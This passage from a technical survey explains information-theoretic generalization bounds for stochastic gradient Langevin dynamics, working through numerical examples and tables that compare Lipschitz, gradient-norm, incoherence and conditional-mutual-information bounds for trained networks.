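With $\sigma=\alpha$, the final weight contains 0.35 nats of information, regardless of the number of steps. Without noise, it would contain infinitely many. But each step adds exactly $\frac12\log(1+\alpha^2/\sigma^2)$ nats to the path, so after $n$ steps the path contains $n$ times as much information as the final weight. Bounding the final weight's information by the path's gives a quantity that one can calculate, but *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam et al., 2019) points out that this bound can be loose when the final weight does not reveal the path that led to it.

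### What the proof assumes

The loss in the bound must be $R$-sub-Gaussian for every choice of weights, as in the Xu–Raginsky theorem, but it need not be convex or smooth. The updates also need not use the gradient of this loss. For example, one can train on cross-entropy and bound the classification error, which has no useful gradient.

The limit $L$ on the length of the updates is harder to satisfy. In a tiny network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, the derivative of the output with respect to $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$, which can be arbitrarily large, so no finite $L$ works for all weights. For deep networks in general, Negrea and colleagues describe the Lipschitz constant as prohibitively large or even infinite, and they replace it with quantities measured during training. Gradient clipping is a simpler remedy. It shortens any gradient longer than $L$ to length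 $L$, and the proof applies unchanged because it uses only the length of the update.

Pensia and colleagues also require that the choice of minibatch not depend on the weights, though it may depend on the data and on earlier choices. This allows uniform sampling, shuffled passes through the data, and schemes that pick some examples more often because of their content. It excludes picking the examples on which the current model does worst, because later minibatches would then carry information about $W_t$, and the noise would no longer be the only uncertainty left once the minibatches are known.

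This bound doesn't need the restriction. The chain rule can be applied directly to $I(W_1,\dots,W_T;S)$, leaving out the sequence of minibatches. Given the earlier weights, the sample can affect $W_t$ only through the gradient step. However the algorithm picked the minibatch, that step is at most $\eta_tL$ long and the new noise is independent of the step. Each term therefore has the same upper bound as before.

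The bound covers any output computed from the path alone, such as the last weights or an average of many. But choosing the weights with the lowest training loss along the path uses the sample again, which adds at most $\log T$ nats of information, or about 9 for 10,000 steps. The bound also covers momentum if the algorithm adds independent noise to both the weights and the velocity. Pensia and colleagues' limit on the information then doubles, and the bound on the gap grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

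### The bound at different temperatures

Substituting $\sigma_t^2=2\eta_t/\beta$ turns each term of the sum into $\beta\eta_tL^2/2$, so for SGLD

$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2\beta L^2\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t}{2n}}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the noise fades and SGLD approaches SGD, while the bound increases without limit, like $\sqrt\beta$. Keeping the logarithm would not stop this growth, because once the noise is very small, each tenfold reduction in $\sigma_t$ adds about $\log10\approx2.3$ nats per weight at every step, which is the information in one more decimal place.

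Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that $R=1/2$, and gradients are clipped at $L=10$. Training runs for 10,000 steps of size 0.01 on 50,000 examples, in minibatches of 100, which makes 20 passes through the data. The step sizes add up to 100, and the bound is $\sqrt{0.025\,\beta}$.

| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | Noise per coordinate per step | Limit on $I(W;S)$, in nats | Bound on the gap |
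|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0006 | 125 million | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 2.5 million | 5 |
| 40 | 0.022 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

At the Bayesian setting, $\beta=50{,}000$, the bound on the generalization gap is 35, although the gap cannot exceed 1. That is looser than the bound of 27 from counting parameters for the CIFAR10 network with 1.65 million weights. The formula allows each step to reveal up to 12,500 nats of information, not far below the maximum entropy of a CIFAR10 image, 17,000 nats.

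Keeping the logarithm would not make the bound useful. With 1.65 million weights, the logarithmic form allows 12,400 nats per step, which hardly changes the result. It helps only for small models, and even with ten weights it would lower the bound from 35 to 2.0, which is still vacuous.

The amount of noise doesn't fully explain why the path-based bound is so large, either. If SGLD takes small enough steps for long enough, with suitable regularization, its weights approximately follow the Gibbs distribution at the same $\beta$. The Gibbs algorithm's bound of $\beta/(2n)$ is 0.5 at this setting, while the path-based bound is 70 times larger with the same noise.

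To bring the bound down to 0.1, $\beta$ must fall to 0.4. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.22 in every coordinate at every step, and each step leaks at most 0.1 nats.

Guarantees for a single training run require even more noise. From Xu and Raginsky's high-probability theorem, Pensia and colleagues obtain that the training and population losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

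$$n>\frac{8R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{I}{\delta}+\log\frac2\delta\right),$$

where $I$ is the limit on the information summed over all steps. With $\beta=0.4$ and $\delta=0.05$, this certifies a difference of at most 0.89, compared with 0.1 for the average gap. Certifying 0.1 with 95% confidence would require $I$ to be about 12 nats. That means $\beta\approx0.005$ and noise with a standard deviation of 2 per coordinate at each step.

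Pensia and colleagues' own SGLD example looks much more favorable. They use decreasing steps $\eta_t=c/t$ and noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{\eta_t}$, and obtain

$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{RL}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{c\log T+c}.$$

With $c=1$ and the other values as above, this is 0.07. But a noise variance of $\eta_t$ corresponds to $\beta=2$. Pensia and colleagues describe this choice as common practice and cite Welling and Teh, whose step size multiplies the gradient for the whole sample. In Pensia and colleagues' update, the step size multiplies the gradient for a single example or a minibatch average, so the same rule makes the noise far larger relative to the gradient. The first step alone adds noise with standard deviation 1 to every weight.

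### What the noise does to training

At $\beta=0.4$, the noise is much larger than the gradient steps. In the example, a gradient step has length at most 0.1, while the noise added at the same step in the network with 1.65 million weights has length about 290. Noise partly cancels over time, whereas gradients can keep pushing in the same direction, so the totals are a fairer comparison. After 10,000 steps without weight decay, the accumulated noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 22. The gradients can have moved the whole weight vector by at most 1,000, or 0.8 per weight if the movement is spread equally.

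The starting weights are also small. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics and other Markov Processes* that standard schemes make the variance of the initial weights inversely proportional to the width of the layer. With a width of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and the noise in the first step is seven times as large.

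Training for longer would not help much. At $\beta=0.4$, the Gibbs density of a network with zero training loss is only $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$ times that of an equally plausible network with a loss of 1. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) uses a standard identity to make this more precise. As $\beta$ increases, the average training loss under the Gibbs distribution falls at a rate equal to the variance of the training loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4, so at $\beta=0.4$ the average training loss is at most 0.1 below that of random weights.

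Their experiments suggest the temperatures at which learning begins. They ran SGLD with a step size of 0.01 on 8,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The training error was 0.5 at $\beta=0$, the same as guessing, and fell to 0.17 at $\beta=500$ and 0.1 at $\beta=1{,}000$. A $\beta$ of 0.4 is less than a thousandth of the first setting at which they report any learning, so a network trained there would presumably still be guessing. Its generalization gap would be small because it would do equally badly on training data and new data.

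Less extreme noise involves the same trade-off. Neu and colleagues say that SGLD's better generalization guarantee comes with a worse training error. Negrea and colleagues compared two noise schedules for a convolutional network on MNIST. Early in training, the less noisy run had a training error of 3.21% and a generalization gap of 0.9 percentage points, while the noisier run had a training error of 5.18% and a gap of 0.16 points. Their test errors were therefore about 4.1% and 5.3%, so the noisier run classified worse despite its smaller gap.

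For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues work out both sides of the trade-off. With a constant step size $\eta$, the average of the weights over the run has a training loss that exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta L^2}{2}+\frac{d\sigma^2}{2\eta},$$

where $G$ limits the distance from the starting point to the best weights for the training data. The last term is the cost of the noise, and at inverse temperature $\beta$ it equals $d/\beta$. To keep it small, $\beta$ must be much larger than the number of weights. But the bound on the gap calls for a small $\beta$. Pensia and colleagues choose the noise and the step size to balance the two, and find that the expected population loss exceeds the best possible value by at most

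$$2GL\sqrt{\frac1{2T}+\sqrt{\frac dn}\,\frac{R}{GL}}.$$

Even with unlimited steps, the bound on excess loss shrinks only like $(d/n)^{1/4}$. If $GL=1$ and $R=1/2$, guaranteeing an excess loss of at most 0.1 takes 40,000 training examples per weight.

Harel and colleagues find a similar condition in linear regression with continuous-time Langevin dynamics, the limit of infinitely small steps. The noise does little harm when $\beta$ is much larger than $d$, and their bound on the gap is small when $\beta$ is much smaller than $n$. Both conditions can hold only when there are many more examples than weights, which rules out networks with more weights than examples.

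In practice, neural networks tolerate more noise than the $d/\beta$ term suggests. Negrea and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 600 units, about 1.2 million weights, on 55,000 MNIST digits while $\beta$ never exceeded 2,000. The network reached a training error of 1.40% and a test error of 4.12%, even though $d/\beta$ was at least 600. Most of the noise must therefore have gone in directions that hardly affect the network's predictions.

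This tolerance is still far from what the bound requires. *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (2019) reports that models could not fit their training data under very large noise, and describes an experiment with noise of a few thousandths of the step size. At that level, the formula allows more than 60,000 nats per step even if $L$ is 1. Negrea and colleagues let $\beta$ rise to 55,000 for their convolutional networks, which reached training errors of 1.81% on MNIST and 6.9% on CIFAR10. With the step sizes and clipping of the numerical example, the bound would be 7 at $\beta=2{,}000$ and 37 at $\beta=55{,}000$, while the convolutional network's actual gap on MNIST was 0.0022.

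## Tighter step-by-step bounds and what they measured

The bound of 35 in the earlier numerical example assumes that, at every step, the gradient is as long as clipping allows and all of it is new information about the training sample. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups replaced these worst-case assumptions with quantities measurable during training. They still bounded the information in the whole path of weights, so their bounds still add a term for every step, but each term is smaller.

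### Measured gradients instead of the Lipschitz constant

In the argument for a single step, $L$ serves only to limit the expected squared length of the gradient. The actual expected squared length does the same job, so for SGLD the bound becomes

$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2\beta}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t\,\mathbb E\|g_t\|^2}.$$

Negrea and colleagues point out this small change and note how close the result is to an earlier bound by Mou, Wang, Zhai and Zheng (2018). The earlier bound comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, a related branch of generalization theory that also relies on KL divergence, and it does not restrict the step size. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, restate it in a form that holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the training sample. This adds $\log(3/\delta)$ under the square root, or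 about 4 nats at $\delta=0.05$. Pensia and colleagues' high-probability guarantee instead divides the information by $\delta$, which multiplies it by 20 at the same $\delta$. Mou and colleagues' guarantee still averages over the noise in training, so it covers a typical run on a given sample and not every run.

*On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, by Li, Luo and Qiao, gives a bound that also uses squared gradient norms but is of order $\frac1n\sqrt{\beta\sum_t\eta_t}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. According to Negrea and colleagues, the SGLD version requires a step size inversely proportional to both $\beta$ and the Lipschitz constant $L$. With $\beta=50{,}000$ and $L=10$, the step size must be of the order of 0.000002 rather than 0.01. Ten thousand such steps can move the weight vector by at most about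 0.2, so the theorem covers low-noise training only when the gradients hardly change the weights.

Measured gradient norms never exceed $L$, but they can still be large. Negrea and colleagues observed very large squared gradient norms during training and argued that a bound based on them would probably not explain how well networks generalize. A large gradient may carry little information about the sample, because almost any other sample might have produced a similar gradient.

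### Counting only the steps that use an example

Bu and colleagues applied their individual-sample bound to SGLD with one example per step. Once the order of the examples is fixed, $Z_i$ can directly affect the weights only at the steps that use it. Call the set of those steps $\mathcal T_i$. Then

$$|\text{gap}|\le\mathbb E\left[\frac Rn\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\sum_{t\in\mathcal T_i}\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{\sigma_t^2}}\;\right],$$

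where the expectation is over the random order. At all other steps, the new weights depend on the old weights, a different example and fresh noise, so they add no information about $Z_i$.

The gain depends on the step sizes. Bu and colleagues take Pensia and colleagues' schedule, $\eta_t=c/t$ with noise variance $\eta_t$, and make $K$ passes over the data, using each example once per pass, so there are $T=nK$ steps. The $\log(nK)$ in the earlier bound then becomes roughly $\log K$, which reduces the bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. Most of the total information comes from the beginning of the first pass, when the steps are largest. The old bound averages that information over the whole sample before taking the square root, while the new one counts it only for the few examples used in those steps.

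With $n=50{,}000$, 20 passes, $c=1$, $R=1/2$ and $L=10$, the bound falls from 0.086 to about 0.066. The improvement is modest because $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only 3.3 at this sample size and the new bound adds some smaller terms. If the step size and noise are constant, there is no improvement, because every example is used in $K$ identical steps and both formulas give $R\sqrt K\,\eta L/\sigma$.

### Predicting the gradient from the other examples

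If a network still misreads most handwritten 4s, any image of a 4 will push its weights in much the same direction, so the push carries little information about which image it was. Negrea and colleagues remove the part of the gradient these images share by predicting each gradient from the rest of the training data.

Their method is easiest to follow when it leaves out a single example $Z_i$, chosen at random. The prediction for the next weights may use the current weights, the other $n-1$ examples and the list of which examples go into each minibatch. If the minibatch does not contain $Z_i$, the gradient is predictable exactly and only the noise is unknown. If it does contain $Z_i$, the prediction substitutes the average gradient of the other examples. With minibatches of size $b$, the error in the predicted gradient is then

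$$\xi_t=\frac1b\left(\nabla\ell(W_{t-1},Z_i)-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\nabla\ell(W_{t-1},Z_j)\right),$$

and at all other steps $\xi_t=0$. Negrea and colleagues call this error the incoherence of the gradients and measure it by its squared length.

A prediction limits information because of a general property of KL divergence. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the weights when $Z_i$ is known, and $P$ any distribution that does not depend on $Z_i$. The average of $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ over $Z_i$ is at least the mutual information between the weights and $Z_i$, and equals it when $P$ is the average of $Q$. A poor prediction therefore loosens the bound but never invalidates it. Here the actual and predicted next weights are Gaussian with the same variance, $2\eta_t/\beta$ per coordinate, and with means $\eta_t\xi_t$ apart. Their KL divergence is $\beta\eta_t\|\xi_t\|^2/4$. Summing over the steps gives

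$$\text{gap}\le\mathbb E\sqrt{\frac{R^2\beta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t\,\mathbb E\big[\|\xi_t\|^2\,\big|\,\text{other examples, minibatch order}\big]}.$$

The constant in Negrea and colleagues' published theorem is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because the derivation uses only half of the one-step KL divergence. Their worked example on estimating a mean uses the full value.

A comparison with the gradient-norm bound shows what the prediction removes. Let $V_t$ be the average squared distance of the individual gradients from their mean, $\nabla L_S$. For minibatches much smaller than the sample,

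$$\mathbb E\|g_t\|^2\approx\|\nabla L_S\|^2+\frac{V_t}{b},\qquad \mathbb E\|\xi_t\|^2\approx\frac{V_t}{nb}.$$

If we move the outer expectation inside the root, the incoherence bound has the same form as the gradient-norm bound, but with $V_t/b$ in place of $\|\nabla L_S\|^2+V_t/b$. The term for the gradient shared by all the examples drops out, leaving only the differences between their gradients, which larger minibatches average out.

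In the numerical example with $n=50{,}000$, $b=100$ and gradients clipped at 10, $V_t$ is at most 100. Even with this worst value, the bound at $\beta=50{,}000$ drops from 35 to 3.5. It reaches 1 at $\beta=4{,}000$ and 0.1 at $\beta=40$. The Lipschitz bound required inverse temperatures a hundred times smaller to reach the same values. With full batches, the bound would be 0.16 at $\beta=50{,}000$, but 10,000 steps would then require 10,000 passes through the data instead of 20.

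Negrea and colleagues state two rates for their bound and take the smaller:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{bn}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\beta\eta_t}.$$

The square root covers the whole sum in the first expression, but each $\beta\eta_t$ separately in the second. The second rate follows because a minibatch contains the left-out example with probability $b/n$, and the root of a sum is at most the sum of the roots. With a constant step size, the second rate is smaller than the first only if $Tb<n$, that is, during the first pass through the data.

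Leaving out more than one example averages the gap over more examples but makes the prediction worse. Negrea and colleagues found that leaving out one works best for SGLD. If the prediction uses only about $\sqrt n$ examples and $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt n$, the bound may not shrink as the sample size grows.

The experiments tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR10. The convolutional networks reached their maximum $\beta$ after about 860 steps, less than two passes through MNIST. After 25 passes, the Fashion-MNIST network had a training error of 8.3% and a test error of 10.8%. The CIFAR10 network overfitted much more and had a test error of 29.9% after 50 passes. In all experiments, the sum of the squared incoherences was between $10^2$ and $10^4$ times smaller than the sum of the squared gradient norms.

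The bound itself did not necessarily improve by that much, because the square root reduces the factor to 10 to 100 and the two bounds weight their sums differently. The gradient-norm bound divides by $n$, while the incoherence bound with one example left out does not. Part of the reduction presumably comes from steps where the incoherence is zero, since a minibatch of 100 contains any given MNIST image only about once in 550 steps. The estimated bounds still show an improvement, staying below 1 for many more epochs than the bound of Mou and colleagues.

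The incoherence bound was smallest when both the step size and $\beta$ were small, but a smaller bound did not always mean a smaller generalization gap. On MNIST, Negrea and colleagues compared initial step sizes of 0.0008 and 0.002. After six epochs, the smaller steps gave a training error of 7.6% and a gap of 1.1 percentage points, while the larger steps gave 6.3% and 1.0 points. The bound was lower for the smaller steps, although their measured gap was slightly larger.

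### Learning from the path which example was used

If the left-out example is unusual, its gradient differs from the prediction at both step 100 and step 1,000. The incoherence bound counts both differences in full, even if the first few hundred steps were already enough to identify the example. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) use CMI to avoid this repeated counting in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*.

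They first prove that CMI never exceeds $I(W;S)$, and that an individual version of the CMI bound is at least as tight as the original:

$$\text{gap}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\sqrt{2\,I^{\tilde Z}(W;U_i)}\quad\text{for a loss between 0 and 1}.$$

Here $I^{\tilde Z}(W;U_i)$ is the information the weights give about one coin, given particular values of the pairs. This alone does not improve the bound for the sample mean, which stays at 1.18 because the sample mean reveals each coin exactly. For noisy training, however, it reduces the problem to a single yes-or-no question.

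Take one pair and call its members A and B. The prediction may use both of them, all the other training examples and the weights so far. The only thing missing is which of the two is in the training set. Haghifam and colleagues work with full-batch Langevin dynamics, in which every step uses the whole sample, so every step provides some evidence. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate where the last step would have led without noise if A were in the training set, and where it would have led if B were.
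2. Subtract each result from the actual new weights. The correct candidate leaves only the Gaussian noise. The wrong one leaves the noise plus a shift of length $\eta_t\|\zeta_t\|/n$, where $\zeta_t=\nabla\ell(W_{t-1},A)-\nabla\ell(W_{t-1},B)$.
3. Square the lengths of the remainders, multiply them by $\beta/(4\eta_t)$ and add them up over all steps so far. The difference between the two totals is the log-likelihood ratio, the standard measure of evidence for one hypothesis over another.
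4. Turn this ratio into a weight for each candidate, and predict the next gradient with the weighted average of their gradients.

On average, a step adds

$$\kappa_t=\frac{\beta\eta_t\|\zeta_t\|^2}{4n^2}$$

nats of evidence for the correct candidate. If the prediction gives that candidate weight $\pi_t$, the step adds $\kappa_t(1-\pi_t)^2$ nats to the limit on the information, so

$$\text{gap}\le\mathbb E\sqrt{2\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\big[\kappa_t(1-\pi_t)^2\big]},$$

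where the inner expectation is over the noise in the run. At the start, both candidates have weight 1/2 and a step adds $\kappa_t/4$. Once there are 5 nats of evidence for the correct candidate, its posterior probability is 0.993, and with that as the weight a step adds less than $0.0001\,\kappa_t$. Very different gradients therefore make the first steps more costly, but they also settle the question sooner.

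This limits the total, however long training runs. When the steps are small and the weights equal the posterior probabilities, a short calculation shows that the terms add up to at most $\log2$ nats, the entropy of one fair coin flip. The bound then levels off at or below $\sqrt{2\log2}\approx1.18$. It is still vacuous at that maximum, but the gradient-norm and incoherence bounds have no such limit.

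### Bound values for trained networks

Haghifam and colleagues computed all three kinds of bound for the same training runs. The table gives their results as percentages of the maximum loss, so a bound above 100% is vacuous. The inverse temperatures follow from the step sizes and noise variances listed in the appendix of *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*.

| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR10, convolutional |
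|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Full-batch steps | 900 | 700 | 1,300 | 2,300 |
| $\beta$ at the first step | 63,000 | 15,000 | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| $\beta$ at the last step | 4.6 million | 1.3 million | 700,000 | 115 million |
| Training error | 4.3% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Measured gap | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 32.9% |
| Gradient-norm bound (Li, Luo and Qiao) | 600% | 245% | 599% | 20,754% |
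| Incoherence bound | 68% | 21% | 83% | 4,113% |
| CMI bound | 45% | 17% | 48% | 72% |
| CMI bound with tuned weights | 39% | 13% | 41% | 63% |

These are useful models trained with very little noise. At the end of the CIFAR10 run, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.00003 per coordinate. The noise could be this low partly because the runs took few steps and computed each gradient on the whole sample, so a single example changed each gradient very little.

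Replacing gradient norms with incoherence made the bound 5 to 12 times smaller, which brought it below 100% on the first three problems. But if Haghifam and colleagues used the published constant for the incoherence bound, correcting that constant would multiply the bound by $\sqrt2$ and raise the Fashion-MNIST value from 83% to 117%.

The strongest result is for the convolutional network on MNIST. Adding its training error to the CMI bound gives an upper limit of about 19% on its expected error on new images, compared with 90% for guessing among ten digits. Its actual error was about 3%, and the bound on the generalization gap was 30 times the measured gap. The network treated training and new images almost alike, so for much of the run the test was only slightly better than guessing at identifying from the path which example was used. The CMI bound therefore stayed close to the incoherence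 bound.

The model overfit CIFAR10 severely, with a training error of 9% and a test error of about 42%. The gradients of training and new examples differed greatly, and the incoherence bound kept growing as it added up these differences, reaching 4,113%. The CMI bound leveled off at 72%, about twice the true gap. Adding the training error gives a limit of 81% on the test error, which is only a little better than guessing.

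This last value is hard to reconcile with Haghifam and colleagues' report that the test's error on CIFAR10 was vanishingly small after step 600. If the path identifies the training example in nearly every pair, then no prediction can average much less than $\log2$ nats, and the bound cannot be much below 118%. A value of 72% would make sense if the path identified the training example in only some of the pairs, but then the test's average error should not vanish. The mathematics supports the claim that the bound stops growing under overfitting, but the claim that it stops below 100% is less secure.

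All the values are also Monte Carlo estimates from 100 runs per problem. Each run needs $n+1$ examples because the other member of the chosen pair must be an example the network did not train on. For the last row of the table, Haghifam and colleagues tuned how quickly the weights respond to the evidence on half of the simulated paths and evaluated the bound on the other half.

### Noise shaped to the gradients

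All the bounds so far use the same amount of noise in every direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked in *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD* whether distributing the noise differently across directions could lower the bound without making training worse.

More noise always lowers the bound, so Wang and colleagues fixed the total noise variance, summed over all directions. For a smooth loss, a standard limit on how much the training loss changes in one step depends on the noise only through this total. They tested the constraint by training a four-layer network on Fashion-MNIST with two kinds of noise, one with the covariance of the gradients and one equal in every direction. The training curves were almost identical when the totals matched, but differed clearly when the noise was matched by another measure that also takes the curvature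 of the loss into account.

Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the individual gradients in direction $i$, and $s_i$ the variance of the noise there. With incoherence as the measure, one step adds an amount proportional to $\sum_i\lambda_i/s_i$. For a fixed total $\sum_i s_i$, this sum is smallest when

$$s_i\propto\sqrt{\lambda_i}.$$

Directions in which the examples disagree more should therefore get more noise, but the noise should grow more slowly than the variance. Wang and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal for a version of the bound in which the two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped. Swapping them makes the optimization tractable because the noise at one step then affects only one term of the sum. They also choose the prediction one step at a time rather than for the entire run.

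How much this helps depends on how unevenly the gradients vary. Compared with equal noise, the optimal choice multiplies the amount added per step by

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\big)^2}{d\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

Wang and colleagues found that, in a network with 11,330 weights, the largest gradient variance was about $10^7$ times the 500th largest. If only 500 directions mattered, all with equal variance, the information would fall by a factor of 23 and the bound by a factor of almost 5.

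Wang and colleagues trained this network on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images with noise based on the square root of the measured gradient covariance. Its training loss was almost the same as with equal noise in every direction, but its generalization gap was smaller and followed that of ordinary SGD more closely. They did not report values of the bound, so the experiment supports their choice of noise but doesn't show how tight the bound becomes. The main theorem also requires noise that depends on the weights but not on the training sample, whereas they estimated the covariance from that sample. A second theorem allows such dependence but assumes that the prediction is the same whichever example it leaves out.

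Storing the noise covariance is also difficult for large networks. The full matrix has 128 million entries for a network with 11,330 weights and would have 2.7 trillion for the CIFAR10 network of Zhang and colleagues.

### Gradient norms as a predictor in diffusion models

Gradient norms, the oldest of these refinements, can be useful even without a tight bound. In 2025, Dupuis and colleagues used them to compare training runs of diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A neural network learns to remove the noise by training on noisy copies of the training images. Its generalization gap is its loss on new images minus its loss on training images.

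Their first experiment stayed close to the theory. They trained a small model with full-batch SGLD on four-dimensional data from a mixture of nine Gaussians, varying the step size and temperature. For each run, they compared the gap with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta\beta\,\langle\|g\|^2\rangle}{n}},$$

where $\langle\|g\|^2\rangle$ is the average squared gradient norm during training. This quantity was larger than the gap but correlated well with it, especially when $\beta$ was high. The theorem also requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian, which Dupuis and colleagues expect to hold in simple settings but did not verify.

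For image models, Dupuis and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam adds no Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not apply. They reasoned that random minibatches also produce noise, with variance inversely proportional to the batch size $b$, and replaced $\beta$ with $b/\eta$. The step size then cancels, leaving $b\,\langle\|g\|^2\rangle$, which they averaged over the last 200 steps of training.

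Across different step sizes and batch sizes, this number correlated very well with the gap on data sets of butterfly and flower images. On MNIST the correlation was strong for most settings, and their analysis suggests that it is more reliable for models close to convergence. Gradient norms from the end of training can therefore help identify the runs that overfit most. But the correlation does not show that the bound is tight, because the runs would be ranked the same if every value were a hundred times larger.

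## Why the summed bound does not shrink with more steps or more data

A bound of 35 would be a minor problem if more data brought it down. For SGLD with gradients no longer than $L$, the summed bound is

$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2\beta L^2}{2n}\,\tau},\qquad \tau=\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

The sum $\tau$ measures training time by adding up the step sizes instead of counting the steps. With $R$ and $L$ fixed, the bound tends to zero exactly when $\beta\tau$ grows more slowly than $n$. Ordinary training often violates this condition.

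For a fixed sample and a constant step size, $\tau=\eta T$ and the bound grows like $\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles it. In *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) write that existing bounds for SGLD, including those based on uniform stability, "grow indefinitely with time".

Measuring the gradients does not stop the growth either. One might hope that the gradients fade as training approaches a minimum, but SGLD's noise keeps pushing the weights away from it. Once the weights follow the Gibbs density proportional to $e^{-\beta L_S}$, integration by parts gives

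$$\beta\,\mathbb E\|\nabla L_S(W)\|^2=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\partial^2L_S}{\partial w_j^2}(W)\right].$$

With full batches, the left side is the amount each unit of training time adds to the sum in the gradient-norm bound. The right side is the average total curvature of the training loss, which does not decay with time. Less noise makes the gradients smaller, but it also makes the factor $\beta$ in front of them larger, which cancels this reduction.

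### More data at a constant step size

With minibatches of size $b$, making $K$ passes through the data takes $T=Kn/b$ steps. The training time is then $\eta Kn/b$, and $n$ cancels:

$$|\text{gap}|\le RL\sqrt{\frac{\beta\eta K}{2b}}.$$

With ten times as many examples, the total information is divided by a number ten times as large, but the same number of passes also takes ten times as many steps, and the bound on the information from each step stays the same. In the earlier numerical example ($R=1/2$, $L=10$, $\eta=0.01$, $b=100$) with $\beta=40$, the bound is 0.22 after one pass and 1 after 20 passes, whether there are 50,000 examples or 5 billion. Keeping the logarithm in the one-step bound would change these values, but they still wouldn't depend on the number of examples.

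The sample size can also cancel when the inverse temperature $\beta$ is proportional to $n$. Bu and colleagues remark that this choice is common, as in Bayesian sampling, and that the bound then does not decay with $n$. According to Harel and colleagues, all earlier bounds for SGLD and its continuous-time version required $\beta$ to grow no faster than $n$, and some required it to be much smaller. If $\beta$ stays fixed, however, the noise in the convex analysis described earlier can add up to $d/\beta$ to the training loss, and more data does not reduce that term.

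The table shows what happens when the sample grows from 50,000 to 5 million examples. Every row uses 20 passes and starts from $\beta=40$ and $b=100$, so training on the smaller sample takes 10,000 steps.

| Steps and noise | Training time $\tau$ | Bound on the gap | Growth with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steps, $\beta$ fixed | 100 → 10,000 | 1.0 → 1.0 | constant |
| Constant steps, $\beta$ proportional to $n$ | 100 → 10,000 | 1.0 → 10 | $\sqrt n$ |
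| Constant steps, $b$ proportional to $n$, $\beta$ fixed | 100 → 100 | 1.0 → 0.1 | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Constant steps, $b$ and $\beta$ proportional to $n$ | 100 → 100 | 1.0 → 1.0 | constant |
| Steps $0.5/\sqrt t$, $\beta$ fixed | 99 → 999 | 1.0 → 0.32 | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Steps $1/t$, $\beta$ fixed | 9.8 → 14 | 0.31 → 0.04 | $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ |

Larger batches reduce the bound because the number of steps stays at 10,000. The bound depends on the ratio $\eta/b$, so this benefit disappears if the step size grows in proportion to the batch size, a common adjustment for large batches.

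### What decreasing steps cost

For step sizes $\eta_t=ct^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the training time grows like $T^{1-\alpha}$. After a fixed number of passes at a fixed batch size and temperature, the bound therefore falls like $n^{-\alpha/2}$. It vanishes as $n$ grows, but may do so slowly. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data.

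Steps of $c/t$, the schedule in Pensia and colleagues' example, give a much smaller bound, but training nearly stops. Going from 10,000 steps to a million increases the training time $\tau$, the sum of the step sizes, only from $9.8c$ to $14.4c$. Along a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent leaves about $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ of the original distance to the minimum. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $c=1$, a million steps cover only 13% of the distance, whereas 10,000 constant steps of 0.01 cover 63%.

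Some uses of SGLD rule out such schedules. Futami and Fujisawa (2023) give two examples in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*. Short sampling runs used to train energy-based models, which assign a score to each possible data point, use a fixed step size. Cyclic SGLD periodically raises the step size again to help the weights escape local optima.

### Counting each example separately

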